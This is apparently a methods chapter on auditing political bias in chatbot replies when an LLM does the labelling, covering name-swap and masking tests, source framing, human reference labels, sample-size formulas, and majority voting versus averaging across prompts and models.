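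The total score also records only how unequal two replies are, not which country comes out better. Masking had a larger effect on which country the judge thought was favoured. Among pairs of replies where the judge saw a clear advantage, Israel had it in 78% with the names visible and 50% with them hidden. For the United States the share fell from 79% to 54%, and for Ukraine only from 82% to 72%. Of the 24 countries, 11 moved towards an even split. The samples are small, with 19 to 38 such pairs of replies for every two countries in conflict or tension, and the researchers could not tell whether hiding the names had removed a prejudice or useful knowledge. Still, an audit of political parties reports a direction, so these figures are more relevant to it than the 0.20.

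Checks against other raters would not necessarily have caught this. GLM-4.7 scored every audited model higher than Claude did but ranked them almost identically. However, two judges can share the same associations. Claude and human annotators named the same favoured country in 96% of the cases where both named one, but the annotators had also seen the real country names.

The placeholders can themselves introduce an error. GLM-4.7 tended to favour one of the two placeholders, "Country X" or "Country Y", regardless of which country it stood for. When the labeller processes one reply at a time, the auditor can avoid this by using the same placeholder for every politician.

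Masking works better for sentiment than for labels such as "left" and "right". *How Stable are LLM Bias Judgments?* (Maab, Hassan and Haider, 2026) replaced the targets of sentences from US news media with pronouns or vague phrases such as "the movement". Qwen-14B changed its left, center or right label for 24.7% of the sentences. Some of those changes were reasonable, because an attack on "the movement" has no clear political leaning unless the reader knows which movement is meant. The model changed only 4.4% of its labels for whether a sentence was biased, but it called nearly every sentence biased and was right only 57% of the time. A labeller that almost always gives the same answer will pass any swap or masking test, so the low rate of change is weak evidence that the labels are reliable.

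### Changing the stated source

Labels can also depend on who supposedly wrote the text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, from 0 to 100%. They rated each statement ten times, once with no source and nine times with a claimed author, such as "a person from China" or another language model.

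When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. When the statements were attributed to a person from China, agreement fell for all four models. On politics and international relations, it fell by 24 percentage points for Deepseek Reasoner, 14 for Grok 2, 5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 3 for o3-mini. Deepseek's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence was 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. However, Deepseek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when the supposed author was Chinese.

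These ratings are opinions about the statements, whereas a label describes a text. A model that rejects a statement may still label its stance correctly, so the effect on labels could be much smaller. For the same reason, the 90% figure does not mean that the models would agree on a text's political slant. But the experiment shows that a few words about the author can affect a rating more than the whole text does.

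The auditor should therefore hide from the labeller which model wrote each reply, which includes deleting phrases such as "As Grok, I…". If the elicitation prompt mentions the user's politics, the labelling prompt should leave that out. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich news article about the study, recommends running each evaluation with and without the source, or checking the results with a second model.

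### Feeding in replies of known slant

Swapping and masking can't detect errors that come from the content. A labeller might treat praise for a tax cut as an opinion and equally strong praise for higher benefits as a fact, whoever the politician is. To find such errors, the auditor needs texts whose slant is already known.

Khetan and Khetan (2026) ran a small version of this test on the three judge models for their benchmark, *PoliticsBench*, which scores political values in role-play scenarios. The judges scored one clearly left-leaning reply, one clearly right-leaning reply and one balanced reply on a scale from –100 (right) to +100 (left). The left-leaning reply averaged +50.1, the right-leaning one –62.3 and the balanced one +15.5. The judges clearly separated the three replies, but they placed the balanced one left of zero.

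The scoring rules may explain the offset. The judges rate ten traits from 0 to 20, and a formula subtracts 10 from each rating, multiplies the result by a weight and adds everything up. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as left-wing, with a weight of +0.875, and "moral certainty" counts as right-wing, with a weight of –1. Suppose a balanced reply gets 18 for nuance and 4 for certainty. These two traits alone contribute:

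(18 – 10) × 0.875 + (4 – 10) × (–1) = 7 + 6 = 13

The reply would score 13 points to the left without expressing any left-wing opinion. The judges' scores for the balanced reply had a standard deviation of only 1.6, so a larger panel using the same rules would probably have repeated the error.

The offset makes it harder to claim that a particular model leans left, but it doesn't affect comparisons between models, because a constant offset cancels out. In the trait-by-trait results, seven of the eight audited models have overall scores between +14 and +28, which looks like a consistent lean to the left. Measured from the balanced reply, the same scores run from about –1 to +12. Another table in the paper gives these seven models scores from +25 to +39, which would remain on the left after the same adjustment.

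One reply of each kind is too few to estimate an offset, since a different balanced reply might have scored 5 or 25. An auditor should write several dozen replies in mirrored pairs, for example one that praises a tax cut and one that praises a rise in benefits. The replies in each pair should have the same structure and equally strong language, and several people from different political backgrounds should confirm that they match.

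### Comparing accuracy for each side

Texts that people have already labelled allow a larger test of the same kind. Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, compared how accurately models label left-leaning and right-leaning stances in one set of news articles and two sets of tweets. They tested seven open models and GPT-3.5 with four prompts.

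In all three datasets, the models labelled one side more accurately than the other, but it was not always the same side. For the tweets, the paper's table of scores and its text contradict each other about which side that was. Whichever is correct, the side labelled more accurately differs between the two sets of tweets, so a fixed preference for one side cannot explain the results.

The way the researchers sorted the stances may be part of the explanation. In one set of tweets, every left-leaning tweet supports its target, such as the feminist movement or legal abortion, and every right-leaning tweet opposes its target. A model that identifies support more accurately than opposition would appear to favour the left. An audit can avoid this problem by comparing replies that express the same stance, such as favourable replies about Party A and favourable replies about Party B.

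For some models, the prompt determined which side had the more accurate labels. On tweets about the 2016 US presidential candidates, Falcon-40B had F1 scores of 0.15 for one side and 0.96 for the other when the prompt only named the target. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the scores were 0.82 and 0.53 respectively. Ng and colleagues found no significant difference between prompts after pooling all models and datasets, but pooling lets opposite changes cancel out. They also found that asking the models to consider the text's political bias before labelling its stance did not close the gap between the sides.

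Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, measured the direction of the errors more precisely. They had GPT-3.5 label news articles as left, center, right or uncertain, and compared its labels with human ones. In one dataset it labelled 60.5% of the left-leaning articles "center". Their first index compares this kind of error across the two sides:

index 1 = (share of left articles labelled "center") – (share of right articles labelled "center")

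A second index covers articles that people had labelled "center":

index 2 = (share of center articles labelled "right") – (share of center articles labelled "left")

A positive value on either index suggests a left-leaning labeller, because such a labeller rates left-wing articles as moderate and moderate ones as right-wing. GPT-3.5 had positive values overall on both indices, but clearly negative ones on some topics. If an audit covers different topics for each party, this variation alone can create a gap between the parties' results.

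Alternatively, GPT-3.5 may have missed the slant in left-leaning articles because it was harder to find. In this dataset, those articles averaged 1,111 tokens, against 794 for right-leaning ones, and their slanted sentences tended to come late. Mirrored control replies would settle the question, since both sides would then be equally easy to label.

The first index is easy to adapt to sentiment. For each party, the auditor takes the replies that people labelled positive and computes the share that the labeller called neutral. The difference between the two shares shows whether the labeller misses praise of one party more often than praise of the other. The same calculation for negative replies shows whether it misses criticism of one party more often.

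### Too many "center" labels

Newer models also overuse the middle label. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 12,000 news articles, split equally between left, center and right. The most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the reference labels 48% of the time and GPT-5 did so 47.5% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. All five commercial models gave far too many "center" labels, and three of the four open models did so to a lesser extent. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, tended to place articles too far to the right. Some of the mismatch may not be model error, because the reference labels are coarse and Kennedy and colleagues do not know whether their prompt matches the instructions used to produce them.

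Too many middle labels shrink the measured bias, and they can also create a false bias if they affect one side more than the other, as GPT-3.5's did in the study by Lin and colleagues. In a sentiment audit, the equivalent mistake is labelling favourable or hostile replies "neutral".

In a second experiment, Kennedy and colleagues asked each model to write left-slanted and right-slanted summaries of articles, then used Gemini 3 Pro to label them. Gemini labelled 89% of GPT-5's left-slanted summaries as left-slanted, but only 61% of its right-slanted summaries as right-slanted. For Grok 4, the figures were 95% and 83%. The models may write milder summaries when asked for a right-wing slant, or Gemini may be worse at detecting that slant. These explanations are hard to separate with a single labeller, but testing Gemini on left-slanted and right-slanted texts of matched strength would help.

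The problem is worse when a model labels its own text. GPT-3.5 labelled about 70% of its own articles "center", but when Lin and colleagues compared those articles with human-written ones, only about 15% came out as center. When they showed GPT-3.5 a left, a center and a right article about the same event, its labels moved closer to the results of that comparison, so giving the labeller reference texts may help. Testing for one-sided errors is most important in audits where each model labels its own replies, like the one by Buyl and colleagues.

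### Why some studies find little effect

Masking had little effect on total scores in *Poli-Bias*, while names and sources had large effects in other studies. These results are compatible because the models had different tasks. The judge in *Poli-Bias* compared two long replies using detailed rules and had to support its scores with quotations, so its own associations had less influence. Elbouanani and colleagues asked for a label on a single sentence, often one in which the journalist's attitude was subtle. Germani and Spitale asked the models for their own opinions, where associations have the most influence.

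The choice of outcome matters just as much. With the same judge and texts, *Poli-Bias* found a small effect on the size of the difference between replies and a larger effect on its direction. The target also matters, since masking barely changed the results for some countries but removed the apparent advantage of others.

The name-swap study is the closest match for an audit of politicians, because it measured sentiment towards politicians and reported the direction of the errors. However, its models are now old, and none of these studies swapped politicians' names in a chatbot's full replies. The effect is probably smallest for replies that openly praise or condemn someone and largest for hedged ones, where the text alone doesn't determine the label. Auditors who ask neutral questions get many hedged replies, so they shouldn't assume that their labeller is unbiased.

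### Running the swap test under several prompts

A swap test with one labelling prompt may give a result that holds only for that prompt. Elbouanani and colleagues found similar patterns of bias when they asked for numbers instead of words and when they restricted the output to the permitted labels. But in *Poli-Bias*, a separate prompt that asked only which country was favoured reversed the answer for three of the 16 pairs of countries in conflict or tension, including China and Taiwan. All three had been close to an even split under the main prompt.

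It is therefore best to combine the swap test with the stability test:

1. Choose 200 replies from the audit, half about each party, that would still make sense with another name. Replace details that identify the politician with general ones.
2. Insert eight names into each reply, four from each party, matched on gender and country.
3. Label every version with the original prompt and with three paraphrases that people have checked. This takes 200 × 8 × 4 = 6,400 labels.
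4. For each prompt, compute the swap effect:

swap effect = (average label with Party B's names) – (average label with Party A's names)

The texts are identical, so the effect should be zero. It is on the same scale as the bias score, which makes the two easy to compare. The following results are invented:

| Labelling prompt | Swap effect, labeller 1 | Swap effect, labeller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.06 | +0.08 |
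| Paraphrase 1 | +0.05 | –0.07 |
| Paraphrase 2 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Paraphrase 3 | +0.06 | –0.02 |
| Average | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Labeller 1 favours Party B under every prompt. If the audit reports a gap of 0.10 in favour of Party B, more than half of it could come from the names. Rewording the prompt won't help, so the auditor should hide the names in the audit itself or change the labeller. Labeller 2 favours neither party overall, but an audit that used only the original prompt would be off by 0.08. That prompt is probably ambiguous in a way that affects the two parties' labels differently, and reading the replies whose labels changed should show which rule is missing.

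Adding invented names shows which party the labeller treats differently. If labeller 1 averages 0.10 with invented names, 0.10 with Party B's names and 0.04 with Party A's, it is biased against Party A rather than towards Party B.

The auditor should compute a bootstrap interval by resampling whole replies, with all their versions. If the names change 5% of labels, all in the same direction, 200 replies give an interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.08, so a smaller sample could easily miss the effect. With four names per party, one notorious politician can produce the whole result. The auditor can detect this by recomputing the effect with each name left out in turn.

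The mirrored control replies should be labelled with the same four prompts, because a prompt that removes the effect of names can still leave the labeller more sensitive to one side's arguments.

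## Checking labels against human judgement

A labeller can return the same wrong label under every prompt. To find out whether its labels are correct, auditors compare them with *human reference labels*, which people assign to a sample of the replies.

Agreement between several models is no substitute for checking labels against human judgement, because models can agree by making the same mistake. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded how even-handedly six models answered requests from opposing political sides. Its even-handedness grades matched GPT-5's 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1's 94% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise reached only 85% agreement. Anthropic concludes that the models are more consistent than people, but does not report how often the models' grades matched the human ones.

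*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared three prompt variants of one judge with each other, and separately compared the final automated labels with a human rater's. The rater agreed with the automated label on only 72 of 105 replies (69%). Part of the disagreement depended on how the labelling rules treat mixed replies, which are also common in political audits.

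### Choosing the replies

Replies to neutral questions are mostly neutral, so a purely random sample may contain only a handful of negative ones. It is better to sample replies separately for each target and each label the labeller assigned. The sample should also cover all the audited models, since their writing styles differ.

Suppose a labeller has processed 1,000 replies about Party A's politicians, and people check 50 replies under each label:

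| Labeller's label | Replies in the audit | Replies checked | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 800 | 50 | 48 (96%) |
| Positive | 150 | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Negative | 50 | 50 | 30 (60%) |

People confirmed 118 of the 150 labels, or 79%, but this figure gives the rare labels too much weight. To estimate accuracy for the whole audit, the auditor weights each label by its real share:

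accuracy = 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.918

The labeller is right about 92% of the time, but two in five of its negative labels are wrong. The neutral labels need checking too, because a 4% error rate among 800 of them means about 32 are wrong, slightly more than the 30 negative labels that are right. If those 32 replies are really critical, the labeller misses about half of all criticism, and an auditor who checked only the replies labelled "negative" would not find this out.

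Two recent bias audits balanced their samples by subject. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) sampled 198 replies across subject areas and user attributes. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) sampled 100 across five policy areas, all from the experimental condition where its three judge models agreed least. This makes the test demanding, so the result probably understates how well the judges do on the rest of the data.

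### Labelling blind

At least two people should label every sampled reply independently, without seeing the labeller's answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the seemingly faster alternative of having people review suggested labels. They asked crowdworkers to assign themes to 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19, with five people per excerpt. Some saw only the text, while others also saw labels suggested by a language model.

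Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned, compared with 81–87% with suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues used the unassisted labels as the reference and 0.79 when they used the assisted ones, although GPT-4's labels had not changed. The suggestions did not save time, but they made the people agree with one another more, so high agreement between reviewers who have seen the same suggestions is weak evidence of reliability.

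The themes were subjective, and many could apply to the same excerpt. The effect may be smaller when trained coders choose between three well-defined labels, but hedged political replies are similarly ambiguous, so a plausible suggested label could still sway them.

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, the benchmark of models' reactions to politicians' posts, Osman and colleagues showed annotators each reply with the judge's label and asked whether they agreed, yes or no. Because this check was not blind, the resulting accuracy is probably too high.

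*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a study of privacy in AI agents, offers a better example. Its eight annotators had no part in designing the prompts or analysing the results. They never saw the tested model's output or the experimental condition an item came from. Where the study needed a single correct label, a third annotator who had not already seen the item settled disagreements.

The annotators, like the labeller, should not know which model wrote each reply. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that warning Democrats and Republicans that ChatGPT was biased against their party made both groups more likely to report such a bias after talking to it. An annotator who has read that a certain model is "woke" may look for evidence of this in its replies.

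People and the LLM should work from the same written instructions. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, did this with 34 crowdworkers, who supplied five labels for each of 1,000 posts. It also recorded the workers' political orientation, so researchers can check whether labels differ with it.

### Agreement between the people

Auditors should report how often the annotators agreed before discussing the labels. A common measure for two people is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does. If the annotators often disagree, the labelling rules may be vague or the replies ambiguous, and an LLM labeller can hardly be expected to match reference labels that people can't reproduce.

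Agreement between people is also a fairer benchmark for a model than perfect agreement. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used GPT-4o to score the partisanship of news segments and compared its scores with those of three trained research assistants. On this material, GPT-4o agreed with the assistants about as well as they agreed with each other. The average kappa was 0.87 between GPT-4o and an assistant and 0.88 between two assistants, a difference that chance could easily explain.

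A judge model's agreement with human scores can be compared with the annotators' agreement among themselves only if both are measured the same way. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, the judge had the higher agreement, but it was compared with the average of three people's ratings, while the annotators were compared with each other one to one. Averaging removes much of the individual noise, which makes agreement easier to reach. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the judge rates better than a person.

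In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, three annotators rated each reply from –3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right), and the correlation between their average and the judges' average was 0.63. That leaves a lot of disagreement about individual replies. Even a correlation of 1 would not rule out bias, because it stays the same if a labeller places every reply a full point too far left. A bias audit should therefore also report the average difference between the labeller's scores and the human ones.

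### Comparing the labeller with people for each party

Overall accuracy can be identical for two parties while the errors favour one of them. In this invented example, people label 200 randomly chosen replies about each party, and every error is one step on the scale from –1 to +1:

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller matches people | 180 | 180 |
| Labeller too negative | 16 | 10 |
| Labeller too positive | 4 | 10 |
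| Average error | –0.06 | 0 |

The labeller is 90% accurate for both parties. But it lowers Party A's average by 0.06 and leaves Party B's alone, which adds 0.06 to any gap in favour of Party B:

error in the gap = (average error for Party B) – (average error for Party A)

With 200 replies per party, the 95% interval for this error runs from about 0 to 0.12, so the labeller may be adding no error or as much as twice the estimate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many replies, or 800 per party. The same human labels can also help correct the bias score.

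### Separating tuning from testing

Auditors who improve a prompt by studying its errors on 100 replies can't use the same 100 to measure its accuracy, because the prompt may now contain rules that fit those replies and few others. Picking the best of several prompts also inflates the score. If eight prompts are each truly 80% accurate and make independent errors, the best will score about 86% on a sample of 100. Real prompts share many errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still affects any score measured on the replies used to choose the prompt, as in IssueBench.

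It helps to split the sample by politician, so that facts about one person don't appear in both halves. If the test reveals a problem and the auditor rewrites the prompt, the auditor needs fresh replies to test the new version.

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected 88,110 replies from 11 models to political statements and needed to label each one as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. Two of the researchers independently labelled 264 randomly chosen replies, with an inter-rater agreement (kappa) of 0.68, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team used these replies only for testing.

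Faulborn and colleagues first used BART-Large, an older and much smaller language model that earlier researchers had used for the same job without training it on political replies. It did badly on the human-labelled set. They then trained a classifier on 1,320 other replies that one researcher had labelled. On the replies it labelled with at least 90% confidence, its macro F1 reached 0.93, about double the first labeller's. Without human labels to check against, they could not have known that the first labeller was unfit for the task.

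### What happens to the uncertain replies

That score of 0.93 covers only replies that met the confidence threshold. Faulborn and colleagues dropped the rest, about a third of the data. They did the same in the test, where the published results by label add up to 182 of 264 replies. The score therefore does not measure the classifier's accuracy on a typical reply.

Dropping uncertain replies can be reasonable, but it changes what the audit measures. Suppose that, of a model's 100 replies to left-wing statements, 39 agree, 21 disagree and 40 hedge. Agreement exceeds disagreement by 18 percentage points over all the replies, but by 30 points if the labeller drops the hedged ones. The share of dropped replies can also vary between models and political sides. Faulborn and colleagues report that base models gave many answers that were unrelated or too uncertain to keep. An audit should therefore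 report this share for each model and each political side.

The remaining errors leaned slightly towards "disagree". The published precision and recall imply that people labelled 55 of the 182 replies "agree" and 39 "disagree", while the classifier labelled about 51 and 44. Excluding unrelated replies, agreement led disagreement by 11 percentage points in the human labels and 5 in the classifier's.

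Whether this distorts the final result depends on how the errors were split between left-wing and right-wing statements. The bias score takes the lead of agreement over disagreement for right-wing statements, subtracts the same lead for left-wing ones and halves the difference. An equal error on both kinds of statement therefore cancels out. If the whole 6-point error occurred on left-wing statements, it would move the score about 0.03 to the right on a scale from –1 to +1. The published breakdown is by label, not by the statement's political direction, so it doesn't show how the errors were split.

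### How many replies to check

A small sample leaves wide uncertainty about accuracy. The *Wilson interval* is a good way to calculate it, because it works for small samples and for results close to 100%. For a share *p* of correct labels among *n* replies, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 – *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

For the 28 correct labels on 35 quote comments in the check by Osman and colleagues, *p* is 0.8 and *z*²/*n* is 0.110, which gives:

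(0.8 + 0.055 ± 0.143) / 1.110 = 0.64 to 0.90

At the lower end of this range, more than a third of the labels would be wrong. The judge scored higher on direct replies than on quote comments, but the intervals overlap widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, checked a somewhat larger sample. They asked nine models about 24 disputes, such as who owns Crimea, and obtained 3,117 replies. A small Llama model labelled the stance of each reply, and Grok-3-mini judged whether those labels were right. People then examined 60 random cases and found 58 correct.

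| Check | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osman and colleagues, quote comments | 28 of 35 | 80% | 64–90% |
| Osman and colleagues, direct replies | 31 of 35 | 89% | 74–95% |
| Alali and colleagues | 58 of 60 | 97% | 89–99% |

The result from Alali and colleagues is good, but narrower than it looks. As they describe it, the 97% is the accuracy of Grok-3-mini's judgements about the labels, not of the labels themselves. They report no measure of agreement between human annotators. Several of their questions also listed the possible answers, such as "Russia" and "Ukraine", which makes a stance easier to spot than in an ordinary paragraph. The 60 randomly chosen replies include only two or three per dispute, so consistent mislabelling of one dispute could go unnoticed.

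To plan a sample, an auditor can use a simpler formula, where *e* is the margin of error:

*n* = *z*² *p*(1 – *p*) / *e*²

*IncompeBench* (2026), a music-search benchmark, used it with *p* = 0.5, the most cautious choice, and arrived at 385 items for a margin of 5 percentage points. If the auditor expects about 80% accuracy, 246 replies are enough. The Wilson intervals for a labeller that gets 80% right in the sample narrow slowly:

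| Replies checked | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 35 | 64–90% |
| 100 | 71–87% |
| 250 | 75–84% |
| 700 | 77–83% |

The size of the audit hardly affects how many labels need to be checked. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) corrects for it by dividing the sample size *n* by 1 + (*n* – 1)/*N*, where *N* is the total number of texts. This lowers a sample of 246 to 234 for an audit of 4,600 replies, and makes almost no difference for one of 88,110. Rules based on a percentage are therefore unreliable. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* cites simulations in support of checking about 1% of the data, which came to 1,000 posts in that study but would be only 31 replies in an audit of 3,117.

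Some published minimums are much lower. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends 50 to 100 items in most cases, and *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) calculates a minimum of 80. These numbers are for testing whether a model can replace a human annotator. A political audit also has to compare two parties, which takes far more items. If accuracy is around 80%, people must label 492 replies about each party to estimate the difference in accuracy to within 5 percentage points. At one minute per reply, two annotators who each label every reply would need about 33 hours in total. Most research teams can spare that time, and it is short compared with the time spent on an audit whose main result could otherwise be a labelling error.

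### Wrong labels and hedged replies

Once people have found the mismatches, somebody should read them, because a mismatch is not always the labeller's fault. Osman and colleagues examined 30 cases in which their multiple-choice questions, direct replies and quote comments had produced conflicting stances. Two annotators assessed all three answers in each case, 90 in total:

| Finding | Answers |
|---|---|
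| Weak or hedged agreement or disagreement | 22 |
| Answer missed the main point of the post | 10 |
| Model said that it lacked information | 9 |
| Stance was towards a person or group, not the action | 7 |
| Refusal | 5 |
| Wrong label from the judge | 3 |

Hedged stances were much more common than wrong labels. One post demanded that Spain leave NATO after a US attack on Venezuela. The model replied that it understood the concerns but that leaving could harm Spain's security. This is a sympathetically worded argument against leaving, and a small change in emphasis could make it neutral.

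The judge labelled only the direct replies and quote comments, which make up 60 of the 90 cases, so its three errors give an error rate of 5%. This is surprisingly low, because 11 of 70 labels (16%) were wrong in the separate accuracy check, and cases chosen because the methods conflict should contain more labelling errors than average. The small samples may explain the difference, but the annotators may also have counted some doubtful labels as hedged stances this time.

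One of the three errors involved a borderline reply. A post promised "a Britain that is better off" under Labour, and the model replied that this was a bold promise and that voters would want the specifics. Some readers will find that sceptical and others just polite. When careful readers disagree about a reply like this, the auditor should record the disagreement rather than force a single correct label.

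### When people disagree along party lines

Human raters have political biases of their own, so using their judgements to check a labeller for political bias may seem circular. The best evidence that supporters of different parties read the same text differently comes from a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that they showed 10,007 Americans anonymised replies from 24 models on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 judgements of slant. The raters compared two replies at a time, which is easier than placing a single reply on a scale.

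Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger left-wing slant and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in the models of seven. In a later round, described by Hall in *AI's Political Architecture*, Republicans again saw more left-wing slant, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five major models.

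The raters' party affected how much slant they saw more than its direction. The make-up of the panel can therefore change the size of an audit's bias score. Suppose that, in the same replies, supporters of Party A see a gap of 0.15 in favour of Party B, and supporters of Party B see one of 0.05. A balanced panel would report 0.10, while a panel with four supporters of Party A and one of Party B would report 0.13.

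Auditors should therefore recruit equal numbers of annotators from both sides, publish the results for each group, and compare the labeller with each group separately. If the labeller matches 85% of the labels from Party A's supporters but only 70% of those from Party B's, its labels are closer to those of Party A's supporters, even if its overall accuracy seems acceptable.

Whether human labels can serve as a standard of correctness depends on the question. "Does this reply contain criticism that the writer does not attribute to anyone?" is a question about the text. With clear rules, people from both parties can mostly agree on the answer, so their labels are a reasonable standard. "Is this reply slanted?" has no such answer on a contested issue, as Hall argues. Labels for perceived slant are survey results that describe how a particular group of people read the replies. A labeller that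 matches them is a good predictor of that group's reactions.

Hall writes that in 2025 language models' grades of slant often differed from the way Americans saw the same text. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead checked its grader, GPT-5 thinking, against reference replies written to illustrate the company's own standard of objectivity. This check can show whether the grader applies OpenAI's definition of bias, but not whether the public would agree with that definition. OpenAI gives no figure for the grader's agreement with human raters.

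Hall acknowledged to Harrison that users may see slant in a factually correct reply or find an incorrect one neutral. Users' labels are good evidence of how a reply comes across, but the auditor has to check the facts separately before calling it biased.

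## Combining several prompts and labelling models

When tests show that labels are unreliable, an auditor can label each reply several times and combine the results. The labels can come from paraphrases of one prompt, from different models, or from both. The common remedies deal with different problems:

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves in place | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over paraphrases | The effect of one prompt's wording | Errors the model makes under most wordings | One full labelling run per prompt |
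| Average score over paraphrases | The effect of one prompt's wording | Errors the model makes under most wordings | One full run per prompt, and scores that no labelling rule defines |
| Panel of different models | The quirks of a single labeller | Errors the models share | One full run per model, and several models to validate |
| Dropping replies with conflicting labels | Errors on ambiguous replies | Errors on which all the labels agree | At least two full runs, and the loss of many hedged replies |

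### Majority vote over paraphrases

Liu tested voting on the question-sorting task, where accuracy had varied widely across 20 equivalent prompts. Each vote took the most common label from a group of three, five or ten prompts. For GPT-4o mini, average agreement rose from 71% between single prompts to almost 90% between groups of five and 95% between groups of ten. With ten prompts, the standard deviation of agreement fell by about 90% and accuracy rose by about 9%. Much of the fall in the standard deviation came with the change from one prompt to three, so a small group may be enough.

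The 95% agreement between groups of ten prompts is probably inflated. With only 20 prompts available, two different groups of ten must share some prompts unless they are exact halves of the set, and shared prompts give the same labels in both groups. GPT-4o mini averaged 71.8% accuracy with single prompts, so a 9% gain from voting means about 78% if it is relative and 81% if it is in percentage points. The best single prompt reached 80.8%, so voting did only about as well as a lucky choice of prompt, though it doesn't depend on picking a good one.

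Ten prompts also cost ten times as much as one. At the GPT-4o price used earlier for the stability test, labelling the 87,000 replies in Rozado's audit would cost about $2,000 instead of $200.

Taking a majority vote across prompts makes the most common label more likely to win. Suppose 70% of reasonable prompt wordings label a reply "neutral" and the rest label it "negative". A single prompt chosen at random returns "neutral" 70% of the time, a vote of five returns it 84% of the time, and a vote of eleven 92% of the time. If the wordings split evenly, each label wins half the time, however many prompts are used. If "neutral" is the wrong label, voting makes the error more frequent, a risk Liu warns about.

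### Averaging the scores

An auditor can instead convert each label to –1, 0 or +1 and average the numbers across prompts. The resulting bias score equals the average of the bias scores from the separate prompts.

A majority vote doesn't have this property, because it discards the minority labels. Suppose 60% of prompts label each reply about Party A negative and 40% label it neutral, while the shares are reversed for Party B. By majority vote, Party A scores –1 and Party B scores 0, a gap of 1. Averaging gives –0.6 and –0.4, a gap of 0.2. Voting can also hide a difference. If 40% of prompts label each reply about Party A negative, 10% do so for Party B, and all other labels are neutral, the majority vote is neutral for every reply and the gap is 0, while averaging gives a gap of 0.3.

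Averaging is usually better for computing the bias score, and voting is better when each reply needs a label that a reader can check. However, an average can hide disagreement, because five positive and five negative labels average 0, the same as ten neutral ones. The auditor should therefore keep the separate labels. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the labellers share, such as the leftward offset in the scores that the three *PoliticsBench* judges gave a balanced reply.

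### Why votes help only if errors differ

Five labellers that are each right 80% of the time can do much better together if their errors are independent, meaning that one labeller's mistake on a reply makes the others no more likely to be wrong. The majority is right when at least three are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

The vote is therefore about 94% accurate. If all five make the same mistakes, it is 80% accurate, the same as one alone, although the auditor has paid for five.

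Real labellers fall between these extremes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, describe their position with an error correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Their model lets the chance of a correct vote vary from text to text, following a beta distribution with these parameters, where *p* is the accuracy of a single labeller:

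α = *p*(1/*ρ* – 1) and β = (1 – *p*)(1/*ρ* – 1)

For five labellers that are each 80% accurate, the formula gives:

| Error correlation | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 87% |
| 0.4 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 81% |
| 1 | 80% |

A correlation of 0.4 already removes more than three-quarters of the gain.

Yang and colleagues measured much higher correlations when they ran one model several times with the same prompt. On LLMBar, a benchmark for judging which of two answers is better, the correlation was 0.944–0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664–0.706 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. This example is a poor test of voting because the model is wrong more than half the time, so five votes with independent errors would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%.

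Their comparison of predicted and actual accuracy is stronger evidence. Predictions of a vote's accuracy were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on a second benchmark when they assumed independent errors, but by only 0.8 and 0.4 points when they used the measured correlation. Most of the money spent on rerunning one prompt and taking a vote is therefore wasted.

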